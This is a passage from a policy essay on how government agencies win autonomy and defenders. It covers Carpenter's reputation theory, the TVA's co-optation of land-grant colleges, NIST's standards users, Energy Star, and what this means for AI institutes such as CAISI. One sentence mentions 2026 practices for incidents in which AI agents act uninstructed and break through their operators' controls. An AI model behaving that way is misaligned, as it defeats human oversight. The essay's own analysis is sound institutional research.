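Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, calls this autonomy, meaning that officials do what they want and politicians and organized interests defer to them despite preferring something else. By that definition, the fees are better evidence than the transfer. Pinchot may have persuaded the members who voted for the transfer, in which case they weren't deferring to him. But Cannon's allies hated the fees and complained bitterly without stopping them, and Pinchot charged ranchers even though they had backed the transfer.

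Carpenter thinks an agency needs a reputation, based on real ability, for doing something nobody else can do in order to be autonomous. If politicians can get the same service elsewhere, they have little reason to put up with the agency's wishes. He thinks the agency also needs ties to many different groups, maintained by career officials, so that its support doesn't depend on one party, class or interest.

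### Two departments that succeeded and one that failed

Harvey Wiley, who ran the Agriculture Department's Chemistry Bureau, campaigned for twenty years for a national law on food and drugs. Congress rejected his bill several times, but by 1906 more than a hundred organizations supported it, including the American Medical Association, the Women's Christian Temperance Union and the Grange, a farmers' organization. Wiley and his colleagues helped write the law that passed that year, and its supporters kept defending his bureau when opponents tried to restrict it.

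The Post Office had few scientists, and its reputation was partly moral. It won the support of reform groups by keeping pornography and lotteries out of the mail. It began rural free delivery in 1891, opened savings banks in 1910 and started a parcel service soon afterward. According to notes on Carpenter's *State building through reputation building* (2000), three new postal programs "found their origin in the department" rather than in Congress. Congress at first resisted the department's ideas because the department ran a large deficit. Officials reduced the deficit, and later worked with journalists and farmers' groups to defeat bankers who wanted to limit the savings program. When President Theodore Roosevelt and congressional Republicans tried to use the department's policing powers against their political opponents, postal officials refused.

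The Interior Department did worse, even though it controlled vast public lands and paid out billions of dollars in Civil War pensions, which gave it beneficiaries in every state. On pensions, it did what congressional Republicans and the Grand Army of the Republic wanted, and its proposal to centralize the system failed. Its Reclamation Service received more than $100 million to develop dry western land, and wasted so much that within about a decade Congress put its projects under outside review.

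The veterans kept the pension money coming but gave the department no freedom. Clients can therefore protect an agency's budget while leaving the agency very little independence.

Carpenter considered other explanations. Size doesn't explain why two departments succeeded and one failed, since the Agriculture Department was among the smallest and the Post Office was huge. Scientific expertise doesn't explain it either, since postal officials had little. Merit hiring, which Congress introduced in 1883, wasn't enough. Still, he had only three departments to compare, and it is hard to measure politicians' belief in an agency's abilities separately from their willingness to defer to it.

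### Deference or quiet control

Weingast gives a reason to doubt that Congress is deferring to an agency when it holds few hearings. Committees hold hearings when an agency displeases them, so an agency that anticipates what its committee wants will see few and may look independent from outside. Members of Congress can also earmark an agency's money or forbid particular spending. Their influence on appointments can be decisive. A Senate study of appointments to two commissions between 1949 and 1974 found that nearly half were made only because the appointee had a sponsor in Congress.

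Rural mail delivery became a test of these rival views. Samuel Kernell and Michael McDonald argued in 1999 that House Republicans used new mail routes to help members facing close elections. Kernell then challenged Carpenter's account, and Carpenter replied in 2001. The two claims are partly compatible, because the department could have invented rural delivery while politicians decided whose constituents got it first. In that case, the department had autonomy over what the program was but not over who benefited.

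The Agriculture Department's record is open to a similar objection. According to Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012), Carpenter credits the idea for the agricultural extension service, which teaches farmers new methods, to mid-level officials who often succeeded despite indifference or opposition in Congress. Lang, in a thesis on the service's origins, concluded that it was "compromised into existence" to guarantee programs that several interest groups already favored. The officials may have had the idea, but on Lang's account they bargained with organized interests more than they overcame them.

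The Forest Service's autonomy had limits. In 1907 Congress barred the president from creating new forest reserves in six western states without its consent, and in 1910 President William Howard Taft fired Pinchot, the agency's chief. The Forest Service survived both and kept its forests, which suggests that its support did not depend on Pinchot alone.

### What the Tennessee Valley Authority gave up

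The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) needed allies before it had much of a reputation. Congress created it in 1933 as a public corporation outside any department, to control floods, produce electricity and restore eroded land in a region where average income was about half the national level. Rival agencies wanted to take over its soil program and parks, and Interior Secretary Harold Ickes tried to bring its work into his department.

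In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied how the Tennessee Valley Authority responded to threats. He called the process co-optation, in which an organization absorbs new elements into its leadership or policymaking "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz 1964, *Philip Selznick*).

TVA officials said they worked through institutions local people already had. For farming, this meant the extension services of the state land-grant colleges. Choices' *Extension Reconsidered* explains that extension is a partnership between the colleges and the Agriculture Department, and that the Smith-Lever Act of 1914 gave it permanent federal money. Its county agents were close to the Farm Bureau, so better-off farmers had a strong influence. Harcourt Morgan, one of the TVA's three directors, took charge of agriculture. He had been president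 of the University of Tennessee, a land-grant college.

The colleges ran the TVA's farm program, and farm leaders defended the TVA in Washington. In Selznick's account the TVA paid for this in several ways:

- It had planned to own wide strips of land around its reservoirs as a conservation measure. Its agricultural staff opposed public ownership, and it moved to buying as little land as possible.
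- It tried to keep the Soil Conservation Service, a federal agency that fought erosion, out of the valley.
- It refused to work with the Farm Security Administration, which helped tenants and poor farmers and had enemies in the Farm Bureau.
- Its fertilizer demonstrations mostly reached the more prosperous farmers.

Selznick found it paradoxical that a New Deal agency had sided with the enemies of other New Deal agencies. Poorer farmers were the least likely to object effectively. Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* describes a director, evidently Morgan, who avoided programs for small landowners, tenants and black people if those programs might provoke large landowners and white racists.

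Selznick also distinguished sharing power from appearing to share it. *Dusty Books?* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018) explains that the real sharing had to stay informal because yielding to outside interests looked illegitimate. Formal co-optation gives people a title or some of the administrative work without transferring power. The TVA's electric cooperatives resemble formal co-optation. Thousands of farmers might attend a meeting to debate the future of their local grid, but the TVA still set the wholesale rates and the accounting rules.

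The fertilizer program also produced organized users. By 1949, cooperative associations that had grown out of the demonstrations served 115 of the valley's 125 counties. The TVA helped organize and manage these associations, whose main activity was buying and handling fertilizer. They had a reason to want the program to continue, but much less reason to care who owned the land around a reservoir.

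### Was it really a bargain?

Selznick measured the TVA against its original purposes, but its directors never agreed on what those were. If Morgan had always preferred to work with the colleges and leave land in private hands, the TVA gained the colleges' support more by putting one of their own in charge than by trading away a policy. The outcome for tenant farmers would be the same, but we would learn less from the case about what allies demand.

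Richard Colignon's *Power Plays* (1997) questions whether the TVA was adapting to its surroundings at all. According to a review by Parker-Gwin, the book argues that Selznick had an evolutionary view of how organizations develop. Colignon instead stresses New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination", according to his publisher, SUNY Press. On that view, the farm program was the result of one faction defeating another.

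The bargain also covered only part of the TVA's work. The agency built its dams almost entirely with its own staff, over the protests of construction companies that wanted the contracts. It completed the Douglas Dam in just over a year during the Second World War, even though Tennessee's senior senator had opposed the project.

The TVA's chairman, David Lilienthal, also used local participation to argue publicly for the agency's independence. His 1944 book, *Democracy on the March*, presented the TVA as decentralized and close to ordinary people. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* calls the book propaganda and credits Lilienthal's story with saving the TVA from absorption into a cabinet department. People believed the story partly because they could see the dams. The TVA used both methods, sharing decisions about farming while relying on its reputation to protect dams and electricity.

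The reputation did not last. By the 1970s the TVA's nuclear projects had serious safety violations and massive cost overruns. American Heritage's *TVA It Ain't What It Used to Be* describes farmers, unions, coal suppliers and local politicians criticizing the agency to visiting reporters. The agency, which had long fought outside power companies, now also faced opposition within its own region.

### Many allies or one

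Pinchot could annoy an ally and survive because he had several. If the ranchers had deserted him in 1905, he would still have had the women's clubs, the Sierra Club and the National Board of Trade. The TVA had only the land-grant colleges to run its farm program, so it had to worry about what they wanted before each decision.

Pinchot's supporters got a policy they liked, but he decided how to carry it out. The colleges, by contrast, got a continuing say in the TVA's farm policy, and they used it on questions well beyond teaching farmers, such as land purchases.

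Sharing decisions wins allies faster, though. Wiley spent two decades building his coalition, while the TVA faced rivals almost immediately. A new agency will therefore be tempted to give allies a say when it has the least reputation to bargain with. That say may also be hard to take back later, since the allies will have organized their work around it.

### Later tests of the reputation theory

Researchers have since looked for the effects of reputation in other agencies. Patrick Roberts (2006) studied the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which won respect in the 1990s by concentrating on natural disasters. That reputation gave it some freedom for a few years but didn't stop the new Department of Homeland Security from absorbing it in 2003, in a reorganization that both parties supported after the September 11 attacks. Two years later, its response to Hurricane Katrina was a national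 scandal.

In a 2002 article, Carpenter analyzed 450 drugs that the Food and Drug Administration had reviewed since 1977. The agency approved drugs faster when the disease they treated had a wealthy patient organization or received more media coverage. It may have feared damage to its reputation from keeping visible patients waiting, or it may simply have given in to pressure, so the finding is weak evidence for agency autonomy.

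Moshe Maor, Sharon Gilad and Pazit Ben-Nun Bloom (2013) found that Israel's banking regulator tended to stay silent about criticism in areas where its reputation was strong and to respond where it was weaker. Their study shows that regulators guard their reputations. It is harder to tell whether a good reputation makes politicians defer, because that requires evidence of what they wanted in the first place.

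### Researchers, evaluators and former staff

An AI institute's most likely professional allies are university researchers, private organizations that test models, and former staff who now work for frontier developers. All of them can judge the institute's work, and a politician might listen to them. But they mostly belong to one profession, and some share employers or funders. If 300 of them signed a letter defending the institute's budget, under Carpenter's theory it would count as support from only one or two groups. Shorter letters from a hospital association, a veterans' organization and a group of state attorneys general would show broader support.

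Private evaluators are also risky allies because they offer a substitute for the institute. They can confirm that its tests are sound, but a minister looking for savings could ask why the government doesn't buy tests from them instead. The institute would need to offer something they cannot easily provide, which might be access to classified knowledge or the ability to compare rival developers' models without working for any of them.

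Former staff are well placed to judge the institute's work. But those who become engineers at an AI developer may need the company's permission to speak publicly, and are likely to get it when the company agrees with them. The institute also loses someone who knew its other allies each time a staff member leaves, whereas the officials Carpenter studied had years to build such relationships.

Selznick's theory focuses on what allies get to decide. A university that comments on a draft test method has no power over the institute. Membership in NIST's consortium may be only formal co-optation if the members do not choose the work. A developer's employee who informally agrees with a former colleague now at the institute on which dangers to test has real power, even without a title.

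Allies other than developers might also demand concessions. Researchers could steer the institute toward problems that make good papers and away from routine testing, and evaluators could discourage it from offering a free service that competes with theirs. An institute in the TVA's position would also avoid public bodies that shared its aims but threatened its allies. CAISI, for example, might keep its distance from a National Security Agency review that developers could not refuse.

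The two theories therefore predict different behavior. With broad support, an institute could publish a finding that embarrassed one ally and still keep its budget and its access to models. If it had shared decision-making with a single group, it would probably never plan a test that might embarrass that group. To detect this, an outsider would have to look for missing work, such as a risk the institute used to test for and then dropped without a technical reason.

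The order that stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments is a poor example of co-optation, since it came from the administration and not from the institute's professional allies. But it makes Pinchot's method almost impossible. His bureau mailed out more than nine million circulars a year. CAISI can now show its assessments only to officials and the companies it tests. UK AISI has a better chance of becoming known for its work, because developers and the prime minister cite it in public.

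## The users of NIST's standards as its defenders

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has far more potential allies than CAISI does. Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and most American industries rely on its measurements, though few people outside laboratories think about them. If people defend the agencies they rely on, NIST should have many defenders, and some of them might also protect CAISI, its small AI unit.

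### Why firms need a common reference

Suppose ten workshops sell metal shafts to ten engine makers, and every company uses its own gauges. Without a common standard, each engine maker has to compare its gauges with those of each workshop, which takes 100 comparisons. If all twenty companies check their gauges against one national standard, they need only 20 comparisons.

NIST maintains references of this kind for length, mass, time and much else. The 1995 Los Angeles Times editorial *Everybody Needs Standards* lists telecommunications, electric power and radiation therapy among the fields that use standards from NIST's laboratories. When Congress considered taking back $19.5 million of the laboratories' 1995 budget, NIST answered that the laboratories gave industry a "common language" that individual companies could not supply. A company that could afford its own reference laboratory would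 still struggle to persuade its competitors to trust that laboratory.

Standards also make contracts cheaper. A bank buying secure equipment can name NIST's Advanced Encryption Standard in the contract instead of describing an encryption method, and both sides know which tests the equipment has to pass. Chip makers build circuits for that standard into their processors, an example of the lock-in Pierson described.

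But the bank and the chip maker depend on a document that would still be usable if NIST closed tomorrow. Anyone can use it without writing to Congress, so Olson's problem of getting people to contribute applies fully. A laboratory that regularly sends its instruments to NIST for calibration would miss the agency much sooner. Users will therefore probably fight hardest for services they need all the time.

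### A battery additive and a dismissed director

The best-known defense of the bureau arose from a dispute over AD-X2, a packet of salts sold as a battery additive. Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, started selling it in the late 1940s and said it would make car batteries last longer. The bureau had been testing such additives since the early 1920s and thought them worthless. It tested AD-X2 repeatedly, once in collaboration with Ritchie, and found no effect, according to Martin (2025), in *Political currents*. Its scientists suspected that customers were happy because the instructions told them to clean the battery posts, top up the fluid and charge the battery slowly, which can revive a weak battery without any additive. In February 1953 the Post Office relied on the bureau's tests to bar Ritchie's company from doing business by mail.

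Distillations' *Politically Charged* (2025) recounts that Ritchie had a thick stack of testimonials and eventually the support of 28 senators. Sinclair Weeks, President Eisenhower's new commerce secretary, had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. Weeks got the Post Office to suspend its order, and in late March one of his assistant secretaries asked the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks complained that the bureau had ignored "the play of the market place".

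Within days, the American Physical Society, the American Chemical Society and other groups protested, and their members sent letters to Weeks and Eisenhower. About 400 of the bureau's staff, more than a tenth of its laboratory workforce, threatened to quit. Distillations reports that Eisenhower ordered Weeks to back down. On April 17 Weeks announced that Astin could stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the bureau's work. The academy vindicated the bureau in October, and Astin remained director until 1969.

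The bureau's supporters won the argument over who should judge scientific work, but not the one over whether the battery additive AD-X2 worked. Senators on the small business committee still considered that question open, and the Post Office cited their view when it dropped its order against Ritchie. The bureau could still publish unwelcome findings, but its finding on AD-X2 no longer had legal effect. Sales of AD-X2 nevertheless collapsed over the next few years.

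The protesters were mostly physicists and chemists, many of whom knew the bureau as colleagues. Jesse Beams, a member of the American Physical Society's council, opposed taking part in national politics but thought the society should help because it "has always been closely associated with the bureau". Car owners, who stood to save money, did not organize. The battery users senators heard about were Ritchie's satisfied customers, and Edward Thye, the committee's chairman, kept telling Astin that they "can't be all fools".

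So AD-X2 is better evidence for Carpenter's argument about professional allies than for the loyalty of people who use standards. It is also hard to know whether the letters or the threatened resignations mattered more to Eisenhower, since a walkout would have disrupted the bureau's extensive military testing. Ritchie was also a weaker opponent than the surgeons who later attacked the back-pain guideline, because he had the support of senators but not of a profession.

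### Laboratories without a department

In 1995 Dick Chrysler, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced a bill with 66 cosponsors to abolish the whole Commerce Department, which included NIST. The bill would have tried to sell NIST's laboratories to a private company that would do much the same work. It would also have ended two NIST programs that helped industry, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *House Science Committee Acts to Save NIST Laboratories* (1995).

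The American Physical Society released two letters at a press conference that September, both asking Congress to keep funding the laboratories. AIP's *American Physical Society Organizes Effort to Preserve NIST Laboratories* (1995) reprints them. Twenty-five Nobel laureates in physics signed one, and leaders of 18 scientific societies, representing more than a million people, signed the other. Neither group defended the Commerce Department or the two industry programs. The laureates mentioned the billions of dollars that industries such as semiconductors and food processing saved by using NIST's measurements, but no company signed either letter.

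Three days later the House Science Committee dropped the plan to sell the laboratories and voted to move them into an independent science agency. The letters may have helped, but the laboratories already had support among people who wanted to close the department. House budget plans that year gave them a 9.3 percent increase. The following spring, Gil Gutknecht, a Minnesota Republican, said he supported abolishing the department but considered the laboratories' work "an important government function" (AIP, *NIST Receives Congressional Support for In-House Laboratories*, 1996).

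Congress never passed the plan, and the department survived. The laboratories received $259 million in 1996 and $268 million in 1997. Their strongest protection may have been a belief that measurement is a proper job for government, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to set the standard of weights and measures. Support based on that belief fits Wilson's majoritarian politics better than client politics.

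### Two programs from one law

A 1988 trade law created both industry programs in Chrysler's bill. The Advanced Technology Program (ATP) shared the cost of companies' early research on promising technologies. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP) helps pay for centers that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers. In September 1995, the Science Committee voted to keep MEP but rejected a similar amendment to save ATP.

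| | ATP | MEP |
|---|---|---|
| What it offered | Grants for research projects | Advice from a local center |
| Who benefited | Companies that won a competition, some of them large | Small and medium-sized manufacturers |
| Federal money in 1997 | $218 million | $95 million |
| Where it operated | Wherever the winners were | Eventually every state and Puerto Rico |
| What happened | Congress replaced it in 2007 and stopped funding its successor in 2012 | Still operating in 2026, after long delays in its funding |

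Conservatives called ATP "corporate welfare". House members tried many times to end it, and before 2001 negotiators from the two chambers restored its funding each time, according to a later bulletin from AIP. But it rarely got as much as the administration asked for. In 1996 NIST's director said she hoped to "squeeze out" some new grants. Harold Rogers, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded NIST, warned her that ATP's $221 million was for grants already under way.

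President George W. Bush requested nothing for ATP in 2008. Congress replaced it with the smaller Technology Innovation Program, which it gave $65.2 million (Schacht, *The Advanced Technology Program*, 2008). The new program funded only small and medium-sized firms, apparently to answer the complaint that large companies did not need the help. Congress gave it no money for 2012, and it began an "orderly shutdown" (Congressional Research Service, *The Technology Innovation Program*, 2011).

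Geography probably helped MEP. A company that won an ATP grant had a reason to be grateful until its project ended, and future winners did not yet know they would benefit. Each senator's state has an MEP center with permanent staff and regular customers. A university, state agency or nonprofit usually runs the center and has to find its own money to match the federal share. Congress now gives MEP $175 million a year, an average of about $3.4 million for each of the 51 centers. Donald Trump proposed ending the program in each of his budgets for 2018 through 2021, and Congress continued to fund it.

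The two programs differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of geography. ATP cost more than twice as much in 1997, and funding for large companies is easier to attack than advice for small ones. The Technology Innovation Program is a partial test of whether funding large companies made the difference, because it excluded them and still ended within about four years. But it was also new and small, and Congress was looking for savings, which could also have contributed to its end.

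### What MEP's friends could protect in 2025

On April 1, 2025, NIST told ten MEP centers that it would not renew their funding. According to the Office of Senator Peters (2025), NIST explained in its letters that it was moving money and staff toward technologies such as AI and quantum information science. IndustryWeek's *Manufacturing Extension Partnerships Regain Funding, for Now* reported that the decision drew "widespread condemnation from the manufacturing community". By April 15, NIST had told congressional offices that it would fund the ten centers until the end of the fiscal year.

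That quick victory did not last. In June Commerce Secretary Lutnick called MEP "outdated". NIST then told 11 other centers to accept new conditions, including a plan to close their programs the following year, and limited them to one month's funding until they agreed. In October it told MEP's federal employees that it was eliminating their positions. Twenty-nine senators objected in December, none of them Republican.

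Congress supported MEP more than the letter suggests. Its 2026 spending law, which needed Republican votes, gave MEP $175 million and barred the Commerce Department from reducing the number of centers. The department still held back money, and nearly 90 percent of the centers froze hiring or laid off staff, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Defend American Manufacturing Act* (2026). Commerce officials justified withholding the money by citing old inspector general findings about executive pay and exaggerated economic benefits. The inspector general told Democratic committee staff that those findings were not proper grounds for defunding the program, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Peters Seek GAO Audit*.

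NIST has since begun to release funds. In July 2026 it opened a competition for 14 centers worth up to $46.5 million in total, and in September it announced more than $30 million for centers in 11 states and Puerto Rico (NIST 2026). But the president again requested no money for MEP in his 2027 budget. Ohio's two Republican senators have joined two Democrats on a bill that would require the department to keep running MEP.

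MEP's supporters did far better than AHRQ's, though both had Congress on their side, possibly because MEP's customers are small manufacturers, a group the administration says it wants to help. Clients can also move from defending a service to running it. *Ohio Manufacturing Extension Partnership Funding Restored* (Putre, 2026) reports that the Ohio Manufacturers' Association took over the state's center from the state government in September 2026. The association now has a strong reason to protect the center and more say over what it does, as the land-grant colleges had in the TVA's farm program.

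Manufacturers who use an MEP center, however, have little stake in NIST's other work. The center helps them modernize their factories, and they lose that help if NIST moves the center's funding to AI.

### One day's warning for a list of software flaws

Another group of users had a scare on the day NIST told Congress that it would restore the ten centers' money. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that a software company and a hospital know they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the list with money from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and other details to the entries.

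In a letter on April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the list's board that its contract would run out the next day. The letter soon became public, and security specialists warned that companies would lose track of new flaws. Before the contract lapsed, CISA extended it by 11 months.

The reaction may have been so quick because a list of flaws is a continuing service. It goes out of date within days, while a published encryption standard stays useful for decades. The alarm may not have caused the extension, since CISA's contract already included an option to extend, which the agency might have used anyway.

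Some of the users' responses also weakened their tie to the American government, since people who depend on a service may save it by moving it elsewhere. Several board members announced a nonprofit foundation to take over the program because they thought it unwise for the whole world to depend on one government's funding. The European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own database within weeks, although it had planned this well before the scare.

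### Who uses the AI framework

NIST's best-known work on AI is also a document, the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. It is voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI, and it groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An organization decides who is responsible, works out where a system could cause harm, tests for that harm, and acts on the results.

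NIST's framework lowers contracting costs much as an engineering standard does. If 50 hospitals each wrote their own questions about AI safety, a software vendor would have to answer 50 questionnaires. If they all asked how the vendor follows the framework, it could prepare one answer and reuse most of it. Workday, which sells personnel software, has aligned its own AI program with the framework. A Texas law in force since January 2026 can protect a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially follows NIST's companion guidance on generative AI or a comparable framework.

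It is hard to say how many organizations depend on the framework. The advocacy group ARI (2026) told Congress of the framework's "widespread adoption" but gave no figures. NIST doesn't certify users, so a company can claim to follow the framework after changing very little. Such a company would lose almost nothing if NIST stopped updating the framework.

CAISI's newer guidance may create a stronger dependence. In October 2026 CAISI, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take actions nobody instructed and break through their operators' controls. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and the new definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. These lawyers could earn fees if this happens, and one of them,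 Frances Green, belongs to a task force in NIST's AI consortium. But their interest in the document is also an example of how a standard gains supporters, because a lawyer who has learned the definitions and an insurer who has put them into a form would both prefer not to redo that work.

### What the consortium's members do

The consortium began in February 2024, under the first American AI safety institute. Its members have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, universities, advocacy groups and trade associations. Each member signs a cooperative research agreement with NIST, a kind of contract the agency has long used with industry. By 1998 it had signed more than 650 in ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service (1998).

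Members work in task groups and comment on drafts. ExecutiveGov reports that Task Group 8, which deals with what AI agents can do and how to monitor and contain them, gave feedback on the October incident practices. Commenting gives members early knowledge of a document they may later have to follow, and some influence over it.

Consortium members can also become public supporters. In February 2026, the Software & Information Industry Association called itself a "proud member" of the consortium when it endorsed a bill that would give CAISI a legal basis. Its statement, published in *Future of AI Innovation* (Office of Senator Young, 2026), praised both NIST and CAISI. But an organization that comments on a draft a few times a year has invested much less than a chip maker that builds a standard into its processors.

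### Letters, and the money Congress gave

For 2026, the administration requested $831.9 million for NIST, about $628 million less than NIST received in 2024. The request would have cut the laboratory account's programs by $150 million and ended MEP, according to NIST (2025). Congress instead provided $1.85 billion, more than twice the request. Of that, $55 million was for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for CAISI.

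Users of NIST's standards do not account for all of this. The 2024 total included $222.8 million for outside projects that members of Congress had chosen, and the administration wanted to end those too. A member can therefore defend NIST's total funding without caring about measurement. The 29 senators who wrote to NIST in December 2025, during the 2026 budget fight, were defending MEP.

In April 2026, in response to the budget request for 2027, ARI and 25 other organizations wrote to House appropriators asking them to raise NIST's funding, including the money for its AI work and CAISI. The signers included Carnegie Mellon University, the University of California, Berkeley, and groups that do research or advocacy on AI safety. A few were companies, such as Workday and Trustible, which sells software that helps customers manage AI risks and benefits as they adopt frameworks like NIST's.

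Two trade associations signed the letter, but no frontier developer signed under its own name. Developers may have been content to let the associations speak for them. Still, the letter seems to come more from professional allies and advocates than from the framework's ordinary users, such as banks and hospitals. As of November 2026, Congress had not settled the 2027 budget and faced a December 11 deadline.

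CAISI's $10 million is about half of one percent of NIST's budget. If supporters won NIST a 5 percent increase, the extra $92.5 million would be more than nine times CAISI's funding, and CAISI might get none of it.

### When NIST's defenders disagree about what to save

NIST's defenders have usually defended the part they use. In 1995 the physicists defended the laboratories and did not mention the Advanced Technology Program. In 2025 the manufacturers defended the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, while NIST cited AI as a better use of the money. An AI company and a small machine shop could both support NIST and still compete for the same $3 million.

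Users of the AI framework could likewise defend it without defending CAISI. NIST published the framework nine months before the government announced the first institute, so it would not disappear if CAISI closed. A bank that follows the framework also gets nothing directly from model assessments that CAISI is not allowed to publish. In July 2026, NIST started a separate testbed program that measures AI models on data their developers have not seen. Lawmakers who wanted to keep NIST's AI standards and drop CAISI could cite that program.

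The incident practices are the best argument for keeping the two together. They draw on CAISI's experience running secure tests on frontier models, so companies that rely on them have some reason to want the tests to continue. They also call for developers to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to CAISI and the National Security Agency. If enough developers did so, and CAISI turned the reports into warnings that banks and hospitals could use, it would have something like the CVE list, and users would notice within days if the warnings stopped.

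## Why regulated firms defend a regulator

A bank can stop following NIST's AI framework whenever it likes. In 1950 railroads had to obey the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal agency that controlled their freight rates, but they were also its most loyal defenders. A firm can have at least five reasons to want its regulator to survive, and it matters which ones a regulator relies on because they lead firms to defend different things.

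### Five motives

Some firms want regulation because it can keep competitors out. George Stigler's 1971 theory starts from the government's power to prohibit, compel, tax and subsidize. Carrigan and Coglianese summarize the theory as treating regulation as a product that firms acquire in a political market and can use to create barriers to new competitors. Stigler tested the theory on state truck weight limits in the 1930s and found that limits tended to be higher where farmers had more trucks.

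A rule can protect large firms from smaller competitors even if it applies equally to all of them. If every firm must spend $1 million a year to comply, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a firm with $1 billion in sales and 20 percent for one with $5 million. The economist Sam Peltzman thinks drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking rules both weigh more on small firms, and that Dodd-Frank led many smaller banks to close or sell, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Stigler went further and claimed that industries acquire their regulation "as a rule", though he "overclaims" there, according to an anniversary article in ProMarket. But a large bank could come to value Dodd-Frank even if it had not wanted the law.

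Other firms want one national rule in place of many. Samuel Huntington's *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952) notes that railroads generally favored expanding the ICC's authority at the expense of state commissions. The ICC could override a state's rates when they discriminated against interstate traffic, and it was usually more willing than the states to approve rate increases. The railroads therefore got a more generous rule as well as a single one.

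A trusted seal helps firms sell products whose quality buyers can't check. Suppose an efficient refrigerator costs $100 more than an ordinary one and saves $20 a year on electricity. It pays for itself in five years, but a shopper has only the maker's word for the savings. A government label makes the claim believable and stops competitors from making it falsely.

A regulator can also shield firms from lawsuits and public anger. In the 1890s Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became attorney general, predicted that the ICC would be "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". In 1948 Congress let the ICC exempt the railroads' joint rate-setting from the antitrust laws. The ICC also sided with the railroads when the Justice Department tried to recover several hundred million dollars that it believed they had overcharged the government during the Second World War.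 The government had not recovered the money when Huntington wrote.

Finally, firms defend rules they have already paid to meet, an example of Pierson's lock-in effect. In August 2026, appliance manufacturers supported an Energy Department plan to change how it sets efficiency standards because they thought it would make the process more predictable. But Walton (2026) reported in *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* that they did not want the changes to "apply retroactively to standards already finalized". If the government dropped a standard, a company that had rebuilt a production line to meet it might have to compete with cheaper machines that fell short of it.

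### Telling the motives apart

A firm's letters to Congress will usually talk about the public, whatever its reasons. Its other behavior is more informative.

| Motive | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Barriers to rivals | Established firms support the rules while newcomers oppose them, and fewer firms enter the market |
| One national rule | Support is strongest among firms that sell in many states, and they accept a fairly strict rule |
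| A trusted seal | Products with the seal sell for more, and firms that have it want the tests to stay honest |
| A shield from lawsuits and scandal | Firms rally to the agency after a lawsuit or an exposé, and ask it for exemptions |
| Past investment | Firms that have complied oppose repeal and also oppose new requirements |

Barriers and past investment are the easiest reasons to confuse, since both lead established firms to oppose repeal. Firms' responses to a proposal to tighten the rule can distinguish the two. A firm that wants a barrier may welcome a stricter standard that its rivals can't meet, while one protecting its investment would rather leave the standard alone.

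Prices can also help measure what a barrier to entry is worth when firms can sell their permission to operate. Truckers bought and sold the operating rights that the Interstate Commerce Commission granted, and those rights lost much of their value after Congress made it easier to enter the business in 1980. That loss is a rough measure of what the barrier had been worth.

### Saving the Energy Star label

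The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched Energy Star in 1992 as a voluntary label for efficient products and later extended it to buildings. The Energy Department develops the product tests, and the EPA sets the performance level a product must reach to earn the label. Almost 90 percent of Americans recognize the label, according to KIOS's *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it* (2026).

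In April 2025 more than 1,000 manufacturers, home builders, advocacy groups and local governments signed a letter asking the Trump administration to keep Energy Star. In May the EPA drafted a reorganization plan that would have eliminated the program, and the president's proposed budget included no money for it. EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin told Congress he doubted the agency's estimate that the program had saved $500 billion since 1992. Most calls to end or privatize it came from conservative and libertarian groups, including the Heritage Foundation and the Competitive Enterprise Institute.

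The defenders included the U.S. Green Building Council and the real estate and construction industries, to which President Trump has longstanding ties. Many industry groups, including the Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers, wrote to Congress. In early 2026, Congress passed and Trump signed a spending law that gave the program just over $33 million, up from $32.1 million in 2024.

KIOS describes the increase as reversing a decade of cuts, while The Independent's *The consumer-friendly Energy Star program survived Trump. What about other efficiency efforts?* describes it as part of the same decline. The increase was less than 3 percent over two years, so it restored little of what the program had lost. The EPA had also lost staff, which slowed the certification of new products.

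Within months, the administration made the Energy Department the lead agency for Energy Star under a ten-year agreement with the EPA, according to Mondaq's *DOE's Energy Star Takeover And Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift*. The two agencies had 90 days to write a transition plan covering trademarks, databases and agreements with companies. The agreement does not specify what will happen to the $33 million that Congress gave the EPA.

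The value of the label explains most of this campaign. Energy Star is voluntary and open to any manufacturer whose product qualifies, so it does little to keep out competitors. Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation argued that if people found the label useful, a private company would supply one. Manufacturers could have accepted a private label if any label would do. Their opposition suggests that they valued the recognition Energy Star had built up since 1992, or doubted that shoppers would trust a replacement. Some of the signers were local governments, which don't sell appliances and probably just thought the program worked.

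Congress also kept funding AHRQ and the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, whose backers had much less influence with this president, so the $33 million is weak evidence that industry support made the difference. The ten-year agreement is better evidence, because officials who wanted the label to disappear would have had little reason to sign one. Still, the firms had defended the label rather than the office that ran it, and an appliance maker loses little if a different department runs the program, as long as shoppers still trust the label.

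### What the railroads received from the ICC

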